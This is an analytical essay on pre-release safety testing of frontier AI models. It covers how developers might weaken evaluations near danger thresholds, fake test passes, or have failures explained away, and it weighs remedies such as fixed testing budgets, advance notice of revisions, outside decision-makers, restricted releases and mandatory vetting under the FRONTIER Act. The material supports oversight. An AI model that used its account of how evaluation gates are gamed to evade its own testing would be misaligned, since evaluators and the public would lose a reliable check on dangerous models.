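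In a simulation of market pressure by Bova and colleagues, developers invest in tests early on, then cut back as their models become more valuable. The old tests keep the estimate of danger accurate for some time, but just past the threshold the models outgrow them and the error increases sharply. A company could then honestly report that no model had crossed the threshold. The simulation shows how this could happen, but not how strong the effect is at real companies. Bova and colleagues also warn that a company facing a deadline may detect the danger and explain it away as a false alarm.

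If evaluators concentrate their tests around the threshold, they may not notice a model approaching it until the company has little time to prepare safeguards. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. The designer of a gate should therefore also fix the testing budget in advance. Otherwise a developer could formally comply with the threshold while weakening the tests that would show a model had crossed it.

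### Making a refusal easier to keep

**Revision procedures.** The designer could announce in advance that any new threshold will apply only to models whose testing begins after the change. It could then correct its mistakes without rescuing a model that had just failed. If the test was faulty, the designer should repeat it with new questions under the old threshold. The Federal Reserve's proposal to consult the public before making important changes to its stress-test models would serve a similar purpose. Anthropic publishes every new version and a log of the changes, but a version may take effect on the day it is published. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026, so even a three-month notice period would have significantly constrained it.

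**Outside decision-makers.** A body that earns nothing from release is less tempted to waive the rule when a model fails. Anthropic's policy partly applies this idea. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report and the decisions that follow from it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. A decision-maker with no financial interest may still be open to other influences, as the Fable 5 case shows.

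An outside evaluator can also help by reporting only passes and failures, as described earlier, because the designer then cannot tell which failing models came close to passing. This is hard to reconcile with publishing reasons.

A company that must publish its reasons for an exception risks its reputation by making one. Anthropic must state in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if it relies on comparisons with competitors, how those comparisons affected the decision. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but doubt that one admitting to unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a pause would have. The reports also rest largely on the company's own account. Publishing reasons therefore does more to expose breaches of a rule than to prevent them, although even that would have improved the handling of Fable 5.

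In Cetemen and Dilmé's main model, the designer can change the test or stop testing, but it must release a model that passes and refuse one that fails. They compare this to a job that guarantees confirmation after a successful probation. Without that limited commitment, a test can lose its meaning. Suppose the test is intensive enough to make faking worthwhile. If every developer of an unsafe model faked, a pass would carry no information and the designer would ignore it, so developers would have no reason to fake. If none of them faked, a pass would prove safety and secure release, so they would have a reason to fake again. In some cases, the only stable outcome is for developers to fake some of the time.

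A consequence is easier to keep if the designer loses little by applying it. In the dollar example, suppose a model scoring between 60 and 65 gets a restricted release worth 20 million dollars, instead of a refusal that nobody expects to be enforced. Developers starting at 56.5 or above still find reaching 65 worthwhile. If everyone expected the refusal to be enforced, the cut-off would be 55, so the designer gives up fairly little. OpenAI's treatment of Astra resembles this arrangement. A restricted release suits dangers that restrictions can contain, but it would be reckless for a model whose developer cannot control what it does.

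### Proposals for mandatory vetting

Sexton proposes requiring frontier models to pass vetting before release. Decisions to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible, which should make them easier to make. Either the government's testing centre, CAISI, or licensed private auditors could do the vetting. CAISI could use classified information and would have no client to please, but as part of the executive branch it would be exposed to White House pressure. Sexton wants to raise its budget from $15 million a year to at least $100 million. Private auditors would face less political pressure but would depend on the companies that paid them.

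The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that the bill does not require anyone to decide before launch whether a model should be released. The auditor would have to report the risk, but a political appointee would decide what to do about it. A developer with a failing model would therefore still have reason to hope for an exception. To prevent this, the law would have to block the release automatically until the model passed a new test, and allow exceptions only through a procedure set out in advance.
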